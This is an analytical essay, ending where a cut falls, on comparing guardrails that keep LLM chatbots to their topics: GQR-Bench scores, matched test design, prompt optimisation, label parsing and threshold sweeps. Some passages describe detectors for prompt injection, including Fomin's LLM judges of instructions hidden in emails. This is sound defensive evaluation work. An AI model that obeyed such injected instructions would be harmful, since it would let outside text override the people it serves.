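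Experimenters need paired queries to test the effects of language and abuse. They translate some supported and some unsupported queries, add insults to others, and compare the guardrail's decision on each altered query with its decision on the original. If the topic stays the same, any change in the decision is due to the language or the insult. The owner has to decide beforehand which changes are wanted.

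Finally, two or three readers check every test label without seeing the query's source. Queries on which they disagree go in a separate group. Deleting them would make the test easier than real traffic, which includes ambiguous queries such as how to divide a pension in a divorce. The check also has to happen early enough to leave time to replace the queries it removes. At the rate Larson and colleagues observed, getting 1,000 out-of-domain queries means commissioning about 1,450.

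## What a matched comparison requires

A fair comparison needs a careful test set, and it also needs each guardrail to have had the same amount of help before the test. In GQR-Bench, the trained classifiers learned from 28,800 labelled queries, while the LLM gatekeepers got three label words and a catch-all. Their scores therefore reflect differences in preparation as well as in approach.

A comparison is matched if the experimenter gives every guardrail the same things, but matching can't equalise what the models learned beforehand. LLMs and embedding models have learned from a great deal of general text, possibly including some of the public datasets in GQR-Bench, whereas WideMLP learns only from its training queries.

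### Five things to hold equal

The gatekeeper's prompt and the labels on the test queries should follow the same written scope, so that both set the same boundary. A trained classifier doesn't take a written scope as input, but it learns the same boundary if the people who label the test queries also label its training queries. An embedding router can use sentences from the scope as extra utterances.

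Each method should get the same labelled examples, not just the same number. Ten legal queries that range over tenancy, divorce and employment are more useful than ten about parking fines. A developer who hand-picks utterances for a router but gives the classifier a random sample has therefore favoured the router.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise, because adjusting a learning rate and rewriting a prompt are different kinds of work. The number of configurations tried and the hours spent are both rough measures, but reporting either is better than not reporting tuning effort at all.

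Choosing between configurations also takes data, which should not come from the test set. The difficulty is finding OOD queries for this purpose. Without them, every example belongs to a supported domain, so every rejection is a mistake and the best cut-off accepts everything. Aurelio AI's guide to fitting an embedding router's cut-offs includes some off-topic queries so that "thresholds don't collapse to zero". The same problem affects a classifier's threshold and an LLM's prompt. A fair comparison therefore gives the same OOD queries for choosing settings to every builder or to none.

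The experimenter also needs a rule for unusable outputs. An LLM can reply to a query with something that isn't one of the labels, and the score depends on whether that counts as a rejection or as an error.

The 2025 tests by Šléher and colleagues were unmatched on most of these points.

| | LLM gatekeepers | Embedding router | WideMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary in words | label words and a catch-all | none | none |
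| Labelled training examples | none | a few per domain | 28,800 |
| Configurations reported | one prompt | one cut-off | three thresholds |
| Data set aside for choosing settings | none reported | none reported | 7,200 ID queries |
| Rule for unusable outputs | not stated | not needed | not needed |

The results label the embedding router "s=5, t=0.5", but the paper doesn't define either letter. The t is almost certainly the cut-off, and 0.5 is the default value in Aurelio AI's example. The s could be the number of utterances per domain, or the number of nearest utterances that the router retrieves for each query, a setting called top_k that also defaults to 5 in Semantic Router. If s is the number of utterances per domain, the router had 15 examples and the classifiers had 1,920 times as many.

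Šléher and colleagues probably chose WideMLP's threshold of 0.99, or at least confirmed it, using test results. They describe looking for the best balance between ID accuracy and OOD detection, and the benchmark's only OOD queries are in the test set. WideMLP's ID accuracy falls as the threshold rises, so they could not have picked 0.99 over 0.75 based on accuracy on the ID validation queries. At 0.75, WideMLP would have scored 82.26 and finished just behind the SVM on bge-small embeddings.

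### Two questions that need different designs

To find out which approach is best given equal information, a researcher gives every guardrail the same scope, examples and number of attempts, and varies only the approach.

Someone who has to build a guardrail needs to know instead which approach works best as normally deployed. In this comparison, the guardrails may receive different information, since collecting labels is part of building a classifier and writing a good scope is part of building an LLM gatekeeper. The experimenter should give each guardrail the same budget and have it set up by someone who knows how to use it. The budget should include labelling, which would take 240 hours for 28,800 queries at half a minute each. GQR-Bench avoided this work by taking its labels from the names of the source datasets.

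An approach can win under one design and lose under the other. For example, a classifier might make the best use of 9,600 labelled queries per domain but still be a poor choice for a company that would have to pay for the labelling.

The 2025 tests do not clearly answer either question. The guardrails had unequal information, and the embedding router's cut-offs were not fitted to examples, as its makers recommend. Aurelio's *Routers* also claims, without giving figures, that a hybrid version that matches keywords as well as meaning "usually scores higher". The LLM prompt gave only one word per domain, whereas developers commonly describe the scope in more detail.

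### The small-classifier argument, premise by premise

The argument for using a small classifier in place of an LLM needs at least four premises:

1. WideMLP's score is close to the best LLM's.
2. The scores reflect the approaches and not what the experimenters gave to each.
3. The owner has training data like WideMLP's.
4. The remaining errors cost the owner less than running an LLM would.

The conclusion is that the owner should use the classifier, although Šléher and colleagues say only that such classifiers "should be strongly considered".

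The claim of closeness was fair in 2025, when the comparison included only three LLMs, but newer models have since weakened it.

The claim that the scores reflect the approaches is the weakest of the four. The embedding router and the SVM can use the same vectors, so comparing them shows roughly how much labelled data matters. With bge-small embeddings, the router scored 50.91 and the SVM 82.94. The two also draw the boundary differently, but most of the 32-point gap probably comes from the SVM's thousands of extra labels. It would be a mistake to conclude from these results that embeddings are bad at routing.

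WideMLP was trained on the same labels and still finished behind an LLM that had none. The mismatch in labelled examples therefore does not explain the LLM's lead, and removing that mismatch could well widen the gap. However, WideMLP was not trained on any OOD queries, while an LLM's general training covers almost every subject, so a few hundred off-topic examples might help the classifier more than the LLM.

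A good defence of training the classifier on labelled ID queries is that such queries are often available and nobody would deploy a classifier without training it. The formal definition of the task also assumes training data for every domain. JPMorgan's team took real, harmless queries from its production logs, and a company automating a help desk may have years of messages sorted by department.

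I accept all of this as a reason not to handicap the classifier. But a matched test would also let the LLM use the same data, as examples in its prompt or for fine-tuning. The conclusion would also apply only to owners who have such data. A new assistant has no logs, and its first users may write differently from people on a legal forum.

Whether the remaining errors cost the owner less than an LLM depends on what users do after a failure. WideMLP blocks or misroutes about 112 more of every 1,000 legitimate queries than Llama 3.1 8B does. The classifier may be cheap if users just rephrase and try again, but not if each extra failure leads to a phone call to a human agent. Šléher and colleagues also say in their follow-up that the choice depends on the relative costs of the different errors.

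An owner should try a bag-of-words classifier first if they have thousands of labelled queries per domain, heavy traffic and a tolerance for false rejections.

### A learning curve instead of a single score

Experimenters would resolve much of the dispute about training data by reporting each approach's results at several training set sizes. Reasonable sizes are 0, 5, 50, 500 and all available examples per domain (about 9,600 in GQR-Bench).

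| Examples per domain | LLM gatekeeper | Embedding router | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | written scope only | sentences from the scope as utterances | synthetic queries written from the scope |
| 5 | all examples in the prompt | 5 utterances | ordinary training |
| 50 | all examples in the prompt | 50 utterances | ordinary training |
| 500 | the most similar examples for each query, or fine-tuning | 500 utterances | ordinary training |
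| All | fine-tuning | all as utterances | ordinary training |

The smaller sets should be subsets of the larger ones, and every approach should get the same subsets. Results from five examples can depend on which five are drawn, so the experimenter should repeat the small sizes with perhaps ten random draws and report the spread. Any queries that a builder holds back for choosing settings count towards the total. Five per domain is too few to hold any back, so the settings have to come from earlier work on other data.

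The whole curve would be worth drawing twice, once with no OOD queries for development and once with the same 50 for every approach, taken from sources that do not appear in the test. The difference would show which approaches depend most on having OOD queries during development.

In the published GQR-Bench results, LLMs get no examples, the embedding router gets a handful, and the classifiers get all 9,600. These results don't show whether WideMLP would be usable with 50 examples per domain, or whether a router with 9,600 utterances would match the SVM. The best LLMs with no examples outscore WideMLP trained on all of them, so on this benchmark the case for WideMLP rests on speed and cost.

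### The 2026 follow-up: more models and better prompts

In their follow-up, Šléher and colleagues put much more work into the LLMs. They ran 22 open-weight models from ten families or release lines, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model got the same fixed prompt and no labelled examples, and always gave its most probable answer.

Thirteen of the 22 scored above WideMLP's 87.74. Gemma 3 27B led with 96.01, followed by Llama 3.3 70B with 95.65 and Gemma 3 12B with 95.57. Among the smaller models, size was a poor guide. Qwen3.5 2B scored 90.58, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 30.67. The same Llama model had scored 41.72 in 2025, so some change in the prompt or the serving software apparently cost it 11 points. (The follow-up describes its OOD rate as weighted by dataset size, but the printed figures are unweighted averages, as in 2025, so the scores of the two studies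 are comparable.)

The follow-up reversed the imbalance, with more effort now going into the LLMs. It reports 43 combinations of model and prompting strategy but reuses the 2025 figures for fastText and WideMLP. Taking the best of 43 slightly inflates the LLMs' results. A bigger concern is that the team did not search for a better classifier in the same way.

The extra combinations pair seven models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, with three further kinds of prompt. The first is DSPy's own prompt, without examples. The second, a "few-shot" prompt, adds solved examples. To choose them, an optimiser ran each model on 30 queries, kept the ones the model labelled correctly as candidates, assembled several sets of candidates, and returned the set that did best on held-out queries. The third comes from GEPA, an evolutionary optimiser that repeatedly rewrites the instructions and keeps promising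 versions. GEPA started from the few-shot prompt, used GPT-5.4 as a teacher, and had 100 queries for training and 30 for validation.

| GQR-Score | Fixed prompt | DSPy, no examples | Few-shot | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 94.55 | 93.56 | **95.74** | 95.58 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 93.81 | 89.70 | **94.19** | 89.88 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | **92.97** | 92.51 | 92.51 | 91.72 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | **90.58** | 80.64 | 70.43 | 81.61 |
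| Mistral 7B | 81.79 | 77.99 | **90.87** | 82.94 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 60.35 | 20.17 | **67.79** | 48.92 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 54.29 | **83.05** | 78.66 | 81.58 |

Few-shot prompting was best for four models and GEPA for none. The bold figures somewhat overstate the benefit of prompt optimisation, because they show the best strategy for each model, chosen after the test. A developer who had chosen few-shot prompting in advance would have gained on five models, lost slightly on one, and lost 20 points on Qwen3.5 2B.

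The examples raised ID accuracy in all seven models and lowered the OOD rejection rate in five. This was a good trade for Mistral 7B, whose ID accuracy rose from 69.53% to 87.93% while its OOD rejection rate fell from 99.29% to 94.02%. Granite 4 Tiny's ID accuracy rose from 37.29% to 94.88%, but its OOD rejection rate fell from 99.75% to 67.18%. Qwen3.5 2B already routed 90.42% of ID queries correctly, so it had little to gain, and its OOD rejection rate fell from 90.74% to 56.40%. It rejected 98 of the 128 machine-learning questions before optimisation and two afterwards.

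Šléher and colleagues attribute the gains to examples showing a model what a valid answer looks like, and the losses to overcorrection. Another possible explanation is that the optimisers were never given an OOD query. Optimising only on supported queries does nothing to preserve a model's ability to reject others. The team report taking their samples from GQR-Bench, whose training and validation sets contain no OOD queries, but don't say whether they added any.

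The results are mixed on whether prompts were scored on ID accuracy alone. For Qwen3.5 2B, the few-shot search chose a prompt with higher ID accuracy than the version without examples (93.78% against 79.06%) and much worse rejection, as one would expect if only ID accuracy counted. But GEPA lowered Qwen3.5 0.8B's ID accuracy from 89.71% to 32.49% while raising its OOD rejection rate to 98.98%, and an optimiser that scored prompts only on ID queries should have discarded that prompt.

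If the samples included OOD queries from the benchmark, those queries came from the test sets, so some test data leaked into the prompt optimisation. If they did not, the optimisers worked on only half of the task, and the table understates what prompt optimisation can do. The samples were also very small. On a slice of at most 30 queries, one answer changes accuracy by more than three points, so the search could hardly have distinguished between prompts for a model already near 95%.

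Šléher and colleagues suggest that GEPA did poorly because a good few-shot prompt leaves little room for improvement, so small edits either change nothing or upset the balance between routing and rejection. That may be right for Qwen3.5 9B, but it fits Granite 4 Tiny less well, since GEPA improved on that model's few-shot prompt.

### Replies that are not labels

If a gatekeeper answers the tenant's deposit question with "This is a tenancy dispute" instead of "Law", the surrounding program can't match the reply to a domain, and a cautious developer will have it refuse the query. This rule is reasonable in production, but in a benchmark it counts an unusable reply as a correct rejection whenever the query is OOD. A model whose replies never matched a domain would have a perfect OOD rejection rate and an ID accuracy of zero.

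The effect is easy to calculate. Let u be the share of replies that are unusable, and assume it is the same for ID and OOD queries. Among the usable replies, let a be the ID accuracy and r the OOD rejection rate. Then

measured ID accuracy = (1 − u)a

measured OOD rejection rate = u + (1 − u)r, if unusable replies count as rejections

measured OOD rejection rate = (1 − u)r, if they count as errors

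With an ID accuracy (a) of 95%, an OOD rejection rate (r) of 88% and no unusable replies, the GQR-Score is 91.4. If half the replies are unusable, ID accuracy drops to 47.5%. The OOD rejection rate becomes 94% under the lenient rule and 44% under the strict one, so the same replies get a GQR-Score of 63.1 or 45.7 depending on the rule.

The benchmark's software leaves the handling of unusable replies to the user. The current GQR-Bench package expects a function that returns a whole number for each query, so the user's own code has to turn the model's reply into a label. An older release took predictions as text, so a reply like "tenancy dispute" presumably matched no label and counted as an error whatever the query. Neither release's instructions give a rule for unusable replies, and neither paper states which rule was used for its LLM scores.

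Llama 3.2 3B had an OOD rejection rate of 99.97% in the follow-up. If unusable replies counted as errors, the model must have produced the exact rejection label almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to follow the format. So the explanation Šléher and colleagues favour fits this rate best if unusable replies counted as rejections.

Even then, formatting probably isn't the whole story. Granite 4 Tiny's results with the DSPy prompt, 90.90% ID accuracy and 76.45% OOD rejection, are a rough guide to how it performs when it answers properly. About 59% of its replies would have to be unusable to lower its ID accuracy to the 37.29% it got with the fixed prompt. The formula then gives an OOD rejection rate of about 90%, but the actual rate was 99.75%. Either its unusable replies were much more common on OOD queries, or it also chose the rejection label too often.

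Constrained decoding would separate these possibilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that can't lead to a permitted answer and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "This" 60%, "Law" 25%, "Other" 10% and "Finance" 5% after "Category:". Without the constraint, it begins a sentence the program can't use. With only the labels permitted, "Law" rises to 62.5% and the query goes to the legal model.

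Šléher and colleagues cite work on constrained decoding but don't report using it. Running Granite 4 Tiny with the fixed prompt and adding only constrained decoding would be an easy way to test their explanation. If ID accuracy rose to around 90%, the original errors came from the format of the model's answers. If it stayed near 37%, the model was in fact rejecting in-domain queries.

Constrained decoding hides confusion, because a model that would have written "I can't help with that" has to pick a label, which may be arbitrary. It also prevents a model from reasoning in writing before it answers, unless the constraint applies only to the final line. Experimenters who can't or don't want to use it should report the number of unusable replies beside the scores, separately for ID and OOD queries. Readers can then score those replies by whichever rule suits their own system.

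### Fence and the prompted GPT-5.2

The comparison by Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase favours the small trained model far more than GQR-Bench does, and it is less well matched. Besides the off-topic guardrail for the cash-management chatbot, they built one against prompt injection (attempts to override a system's instructions) for a search engine over financial reports. The injection test had 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries. The last row below is the calculated score of a guardrail that accepts every query.

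| | Off-topic: macro-F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro-F1 | Injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Nomic embedding model, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 1B, not fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Accepting everything | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

On off-topic queries, the fine-tuned Gemma's accuracy of 0.76 is slightly below the 0.77 for accepting everything. The rounded figures imply that it caught 21 to 23 of the 46 off-topic queries and blocked 22 to 26 of the 154 legitimate ones. An owner who fears off-topic answers might still find that useful, though many owners would not accept the exchange. The injection guardrail is clearly useful, as its accuracy is 15 points higher than accepting everything would give.

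By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 blocked two of the 46 off-topic queries and 11 to 13 on-topic ones. Since most of the queries it blocked were on-topic, its prompt probably defined "on-topic" differently than the human annotators did.

Having another LLM write that prompt kept the experimenters from favouring GPT-5.2, but it didn't give GPT-5.2 an equal chance. Lakara and colleagues trained Gemma on 500 labelled queries and used another 100 to pick the best version during training. They report no examples or tuning for GPT-5.2.

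Their control experiment shows how much the tuning mattered. They trained the same Gemma model on the same number of queries, but generated the off-topic ones in a single pass, without the rounds of feedback that had improved the generating LLM's prompt. Macro-F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.45, level with GPT-5.2, so Gemma's whole advantage on this task came from that feedback. Nobody knows whether similar tuning of GPT-5.2's prompt would have raised its score too.

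The feedback rounds made the synthetic queries more realistic, which probably helped by removing a shortcut. In the training data, every off-topic query was synthetic and every on-topic query was real, so Gemma could have learned to detect machine-written text instead of off-topic queries. At first the team also revised the prompt of the LLM that gave the feedback, but they froze it because it drifted from distinguishing real and synthetic queries towards distinguishing safe and harmful ones.

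The Gemma model without fine-tuning may be another case of unusable outputs. Its scores on both tasks match those for accepting every query, so either it labelled every query safe, or the program couldn't parse its replies and treated them as safe. If the program couldn't parse them, fine-tuning partly taught the model how to answer, and the improvement from 0.44 to 0.66 overstates what it learned about the topic.

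In a matched rerun, GPT-5.2's prompt would include the written topic definition that the team gave the generating LLM and examples from the same 500 training queries. The prompt would go through as many rounds of revision as the synthetic data did, with the same 100 validation queries used to choose between versions. The 200 real test queries could stay the same, provided nobody had used them to write the new prompt.

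## Scores, thresholds and threshold sweeps

A comparison that measures each guardrail at a single threshold can mislead, even when all of them have had the same scope, examples and tuning. A stricter threshold rejects more OOD queries but also more legitimate ones, so a guardrail with a poor result may separate the two groups well but have its threshold in the wrong place. To check, the experimenter records the score behind each decision and calculates the error rates at every possible threshold. This threshold sweep needs no extra model runs because the scores stay the same.

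### What each approach uses as a score

Here, a higher score means a query looks more like a supported one, and the guardrail rejects any query that scores below the threshold. An embedding router's score is the highest cosine similarity between the query and any utterance, which was 0.96 for the tenant's deposit question. The score of a classifier with sigmoid outputs is its largest output, which was 0.997 for the same question.

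A prompted LLM returns a word, so getting a score from it takes more work. To get one, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study of safety and hallucination detectors, wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves, up to the point where the label belongs. They then read off the probabilities of the permitted labels, "Safe" and "Unsafe", as the next token and rescaled the two to sum to 1.

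The method also works for a gatekeeper with four labels, with the same rescaling as in constrained decoding. In that example, "Law" ends up with 62.5%, "Other" with 25% and "Finance" with 12.5%. The score could be the probability of the best domain (0.625) or of all the domains together (0.75). The combined probability is better for deciding whether to reject a query. For example, a question about dividing a pension in a divorce might get 48% for law, 47% for finance and 5% for "Other". Its best domain scores only 0.48, although the combined probability that it fits some domain is 0.95.

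A developer can instead ask the LLM to state its confidence as a number, which works even when the provider hides the probabilities. Chegini and colleagues found these stated confidences much less useful when few false alarms are allowed. On several datasets, a classifier that used them caught nothing at a false-alarm rate of 1%, probably because many texts had the same score. If 3% of harmless texts get the highest confidence the model ever states, any cut-off that flags harmful texts also flags that 3%, so the classifier can stay under 1% only by flagging nothing.

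### ROC curves, AUROC and open-set curves

Suppose four ID queries score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four OOD queries score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | ID queries rejected | OOD queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the OOD rejection rate against the false-rejection rate as the threshold moves from the lowest score to the highest. The area under it, called AUROC or AUC, is the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the ID query scores higher, with ties counting as half. Here that is 13 of the 16 pairs, or 0.81. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale, and needs no threshold.

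AUROC also covers thresholds that no owner would use, such as one that blocks 60% of legitimate queries. A more practical figure is the OOD rejection rate at a fixed false-rejection rate, say 1% or 5%. Readers need to check which error a paper holds fixed, because "false positive" usually means a blocked harmless query in safety research but often means an accepted OOD query in research on OOD detection.

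AUROC has a further weakness for routers because it ignores where the accepted queries go. A router that accepted every ID query, rejected every OOD query and sent every legal question to the health model would have an AUROC of 1. The open-set classification rate curve, which Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced in 2018, counts misrouting as well. At each threshold t it plots

ID accuracy(t) = share of all ID queries that score at least t and go to the correct domain

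against

false-acceptance rate(t) = share of all OOD queries that score at least t

If the example query that scored 0.8 went to the wrong domain, ID accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 would be 2 out of 4, although the guardrail accepted three. At the lowest threshold the guardrail accepts every query, so ID accuracy there measures how well it tells the domains apart. ID accuracy in GQR-Bench already counts misrouted queries as errors, so each published pair of ID accuracy and OOD rejection rate is one point on such a curve. Most guardrails in the benchmark have only one published pair.

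### GQR-Bench at matched operating points

Three guardrails in the 2025 tests happen to have nearly the same ID accuracy, so their OOD rejection rates are directly comparable. fastText rejects 68.85% of OOD queries at 95.80% ID accuracy, GPT-4o-mini rejects 87.85% at 95.70%, and Llama 3.1 8B rejects 88.00% at 95.66%. With nearly the same accuracy on legitimate queries, fastText admits about 2.6 times as many OOD queries as Llama.

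WideMLP is the only guardrail for which Šléher and colleagues published several thresholds.

| WideMLP threshold | ID accuracy | OOD rejection rate | Web Questions | Machine Learning | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93.67 | 73.33 | 92.91 | 84.38 | 47.34 |
| 0.90 | 90.91 | 80.39 | 95.57 | 89.84 | 56.93 |
| 0.99 | 84.49 | 91.25 | 99.16 | 93.75 | 80.60 |

Llama's rejection rate of 88.00% is about 70% of the way from WideMLP's rate at a threshold of 0.90 (80.39%) to its rate at 0.99 (91.25%). The same interpolation between WideMLP's ID accuracies at those thresholds, 90.91% and 84.49%, gives about 86.4%, which is 9 points below Llama's. An owner could get this result by applying the 0.99 threshold to a random 70% of queries and the 0.90 threshold to the rest. A single threshold in between might do better, but its ID accuracy couldn't exceed 90.91%, because ID accuracy can only fall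 as the threshold rises. Llama's lead at this rejection rate is therefore at least 4.7 points.

Matching ID accuracy also changes the ranking of the trained classifiers. WideMLP has a GQR-Score of 87.74 and fastText has 80.12, but WideMLP would need a threshold below 0.75 to reach fastText's ID accuracy. If the trend between WideMLP's two lower thresholds continued, it would then reject about 68% of OOD queries, nearly the same as fastText. The 7.6-point gap between their scores may come entirely from where each threshold was set.

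The SVM on bge-small embeddings rejected 71.15% of OOD queries at an ID accuracy of 99.42%. By the same extrapolation, WideMLP's ID accuracy at that rejection rate would be about 94.5%. The SVM would therefore be ahead by about 5 points, even though its GQR-Score is nearly 5 points lower. Only one setting was published, so we don't know whether the SVM would keep this lead at stricter settings.

A curve that averages all seven OOD sets can also hide differences between them. Raising WideMLP's threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 adds 33 points of rejection on the Slovak hate-speech set but only 6 on Web Questions. An owner who only cares about benign off-topic questions in English would have little reason to use the stricter setting. At 0.75, WideMLP already rejects more of both benign sets than Llama does (92.91% against 90.55%, and 84.38% against 46.09%), and its ID accuracy is only 2 points lower.

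The fine-tuned encoders show most clearly why one threshold is not enough. Multilingual BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder of the same type, rejected just under 20% of OOD queries, but Šléher and colleagues report them only at a threshold of 0.99. At that threshold BERT got about 9 of the 9,000 ID queries wrong, while Llama got about 390 wrong. BERT could therefore reject about 380 more legitimate queries before its ID accuracy fell to Llama's level, and nobody has published how many OOD queries it would then reject.

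A threshold above 0.99 might help BERT a lot, because a sigmoid compresses high scores. Suppose a typical ID query has a raw score of 9 and a typical OOD query has a raw score of 6. Their sigmoids are 0.9999 and 0.9975, so both pass at 0.99, but a threshold of 0.999 separates them. BERT may also rank the two groups badly, in which case no threshold would help. The published results fit both explanations. A sweep over the raw scores would show which is right, and would avoid the ties that occur when the computer rounds sigmoids to exactly 1.

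Llama 3.2 3B had the opposite problem, rejecting nearly everything, but it too might do well with a different threshold. If it gives "Other" a 60% probability on most legal questions and 99% on most OOD queries, rejecting only above 90% would make it a good gatekeeper.

### Good separation with a bad cut-off

In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) published both AUROC and F1 for most of the guardrails they tested, so readers can see how much a poor threshold lowers F1. The guardrails had to detect user messages that were off-topic for a given system prompt. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked queries that really are off-topic) and recall (the share of off-topic queries that the guardrail blocks). Because real data is rarely available before a chatbot launches, the researchers had GPT-4o write more than two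 million pairs of system prompt and user message, half of them off-topic. To make the pairs more varied, they changed the subject, length and style and added random seed words.

They fine-tuned two small models on part of this data: a bi-encoder, which embeds the system prompt and the message separately, and a cross-encoder, which reads them together. The comparison also included ColBERT, which stores a vector for every token and matches the tokens of one text to those of the other. The results below are for 17,201 held-out pairs.

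| Guardrail | AUROC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini as a zero-shot classifier | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | none | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to refuse off-topic requests | none | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
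| Nearest neighbours among six examples | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| ColBERT, not fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Cross-encoder, not fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

(The F1 for GPT-4o mini with refusal instructions looks like a misprint, since its precision and recall give 0.88.)

Cosine similarity has the worst F1 but a much better AUROC than ColBERT or the untuned cross-encoder. Chua and colleagues set its threshold by a rule of thumb. If half the test pairs were off-topic, as in the full dataset, cosine similarity blocked about 1% of legitimate messages but caught only 42% of off-topic ones. The untuned cross-encoder blocked about 82% of legitimate messages. A better threshold would probably have given cosine similarity a higher F1 than both. If its scores for legitimate and off-topic messages followed bell curves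 of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.89, a threshold could classify about 81% of each group correctly, for an F1 of about 0.81.

The near-perfect top results are weaker evidence about real traffic because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs, and a classifier could learn patterns in its writing. Chua and colleagues, however, report similar performance on pairs from three other LLMs. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts that they paired with random system prompts, AUROC fell to 0.80 for the fine-tuned cross-encoder and 0.92 for the bi-encoder. Some of this drop may be due to the labels, because a harmless prompt paired with a random, narrow system prompt is usually off-topic too.

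### High accuracy, low recall at a strict limit

A guardrail can have high AUROC and accuracy and still be useless at the threshold its owner needs. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text and tested it on nine datasets, with and without written reasoning before the label. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but when they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, it lowered average recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

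With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. On the XSTest dataset, it caught 97.4% of unsafe texts at the default threshold, but none at a 1% false-alarm rate and 2.6% at a 5% rate.

Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of texts the classifier got wrong. In one example, a safe text's estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote out its reasoning. A threshold that keeps false alarms at 1% has to be higher than the scores of nearly all such safe texts, so it also misses most of the unsafe ones. Without reasoning, the mistakes had more moderate scores, so a strict threshold could exclude them.

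Reasoning performed better at looser limits. The two ROC curves cross, so neither mode is better at every setting. Combining the scores of the two modes kept most of both advantages but requires running the model twice. The experiments didn't cover topical routing, where the model may be less confident when it is wrong, but a gatekeeper that reasons before choosing a domain should be tested the same way.

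### The wording of a prompt as a hidden threshold

If an experimenter records only an LLM's label, the prompt determines the operating point. In a separate experiment, Fomin measured how far that point can move when Llama 3.1 8B judges whether prompts are malicious. The 10,054 test prompts came from six datasets, three of indirect injections (instructions hidden in material such as an email) and three of harmless prompts. The last row shows Fomin's classifier, which uses the model's internal activations.

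| Judge | Injections detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt with three examples | 46.0 | 3.5 |
| Prompt that assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0 | 18.9 |
| Activation classifier, threshold 0.5 | 68.2 | 3.4 |

Naming the attack was a clear improvement, because the judge then detected more injections and raised fewer false alarms. The other two changes are harder to interpret because they raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The model may have become better at telling injections from harmless inputs, or only more likely to flag any input. The analyst prompt was unusable either way, since it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Only the judge with three examples and the activation classifier have nearly equal false-alarm rates, and at that rate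 the activation classifier's detection rate is 22 percentage points higher.

Fomin's argument that an LLM judge can't be smoothly thresholded, and that each prompt is a single fixed operating point, holds for the judge's written replies. But Llama 3.1 8B has open weights, so Fomin could have used label probabilities, as Chegini and colleagues did, to plot a curve for each prompt. Those curves would have made it possible to tell a better judge from a stricter one.

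The gatekeeper prompt in GQR-Bench is biased toward rejection because it requires the model to choose "Other" for anything that does not "clearly belong" to law, finance or health. Deleting "clearly" might well lower the rejection rate and raise ID accuracy without changing the model's ability to tell in-domain queries from out-of-domain ones.

### Choosing a threshold without the test set

A sweep describes what a guardrail could do, but a deployed guardrail needs one threshold, which its builder has to choose before seeing the OOD test queries. The builder can't simply maximise accuracy on ID queries, since that favours accepting everything. Deciding in advance how many false rejections to allow avoids the problem:

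1. Set aside n ID queries that played no part in training or in choosing other settings.
2. Choose an acceptable false-rejection rate α, such as 5%.
3. Compute the score of each query and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.
5. Freeze the threshold and run the test.

A new query from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls below the k-th score is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With all 7,200 validation queries in GQR-Bench and α = 5%, k is 360. With only 100 queries, the false-rejection rate is still right on average, but a single threshold could easily reject 2% or 9% of new queries. The rule limits only false rejections, so misrouted queries lower ID accuracy further.

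Šléher and colleagues don't state which data they used to choose the 0.99 threshold, but they probably relied partly on test results. They describe trying thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, but report results for 0.75, 0.90 and 0.99. WideMLP's GQR-Score rises with the threshold, from 82.26 to 85.33 to 87.74. The best threshold for this test could be above 0.99, the highest value they tried. They also used 0.99 for the encoders, without reporting any alternatives.

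The 5% rule would have moved these guardrails' thresholds in different directions. At 0.75, WideMLP loses 6.33% of ID queries to rejection and misrouting combined, so its threshold would probably fall to near 0.75, with a GQR-Score near 82. BERT loses only 0.10% at 0.99, so its threshold would rise. The shared threshold of 0.99 treated the two unequally, because WideMLP lost up to 155 times as many ID queries as BERT.

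### Whether a threshold carries over to new data

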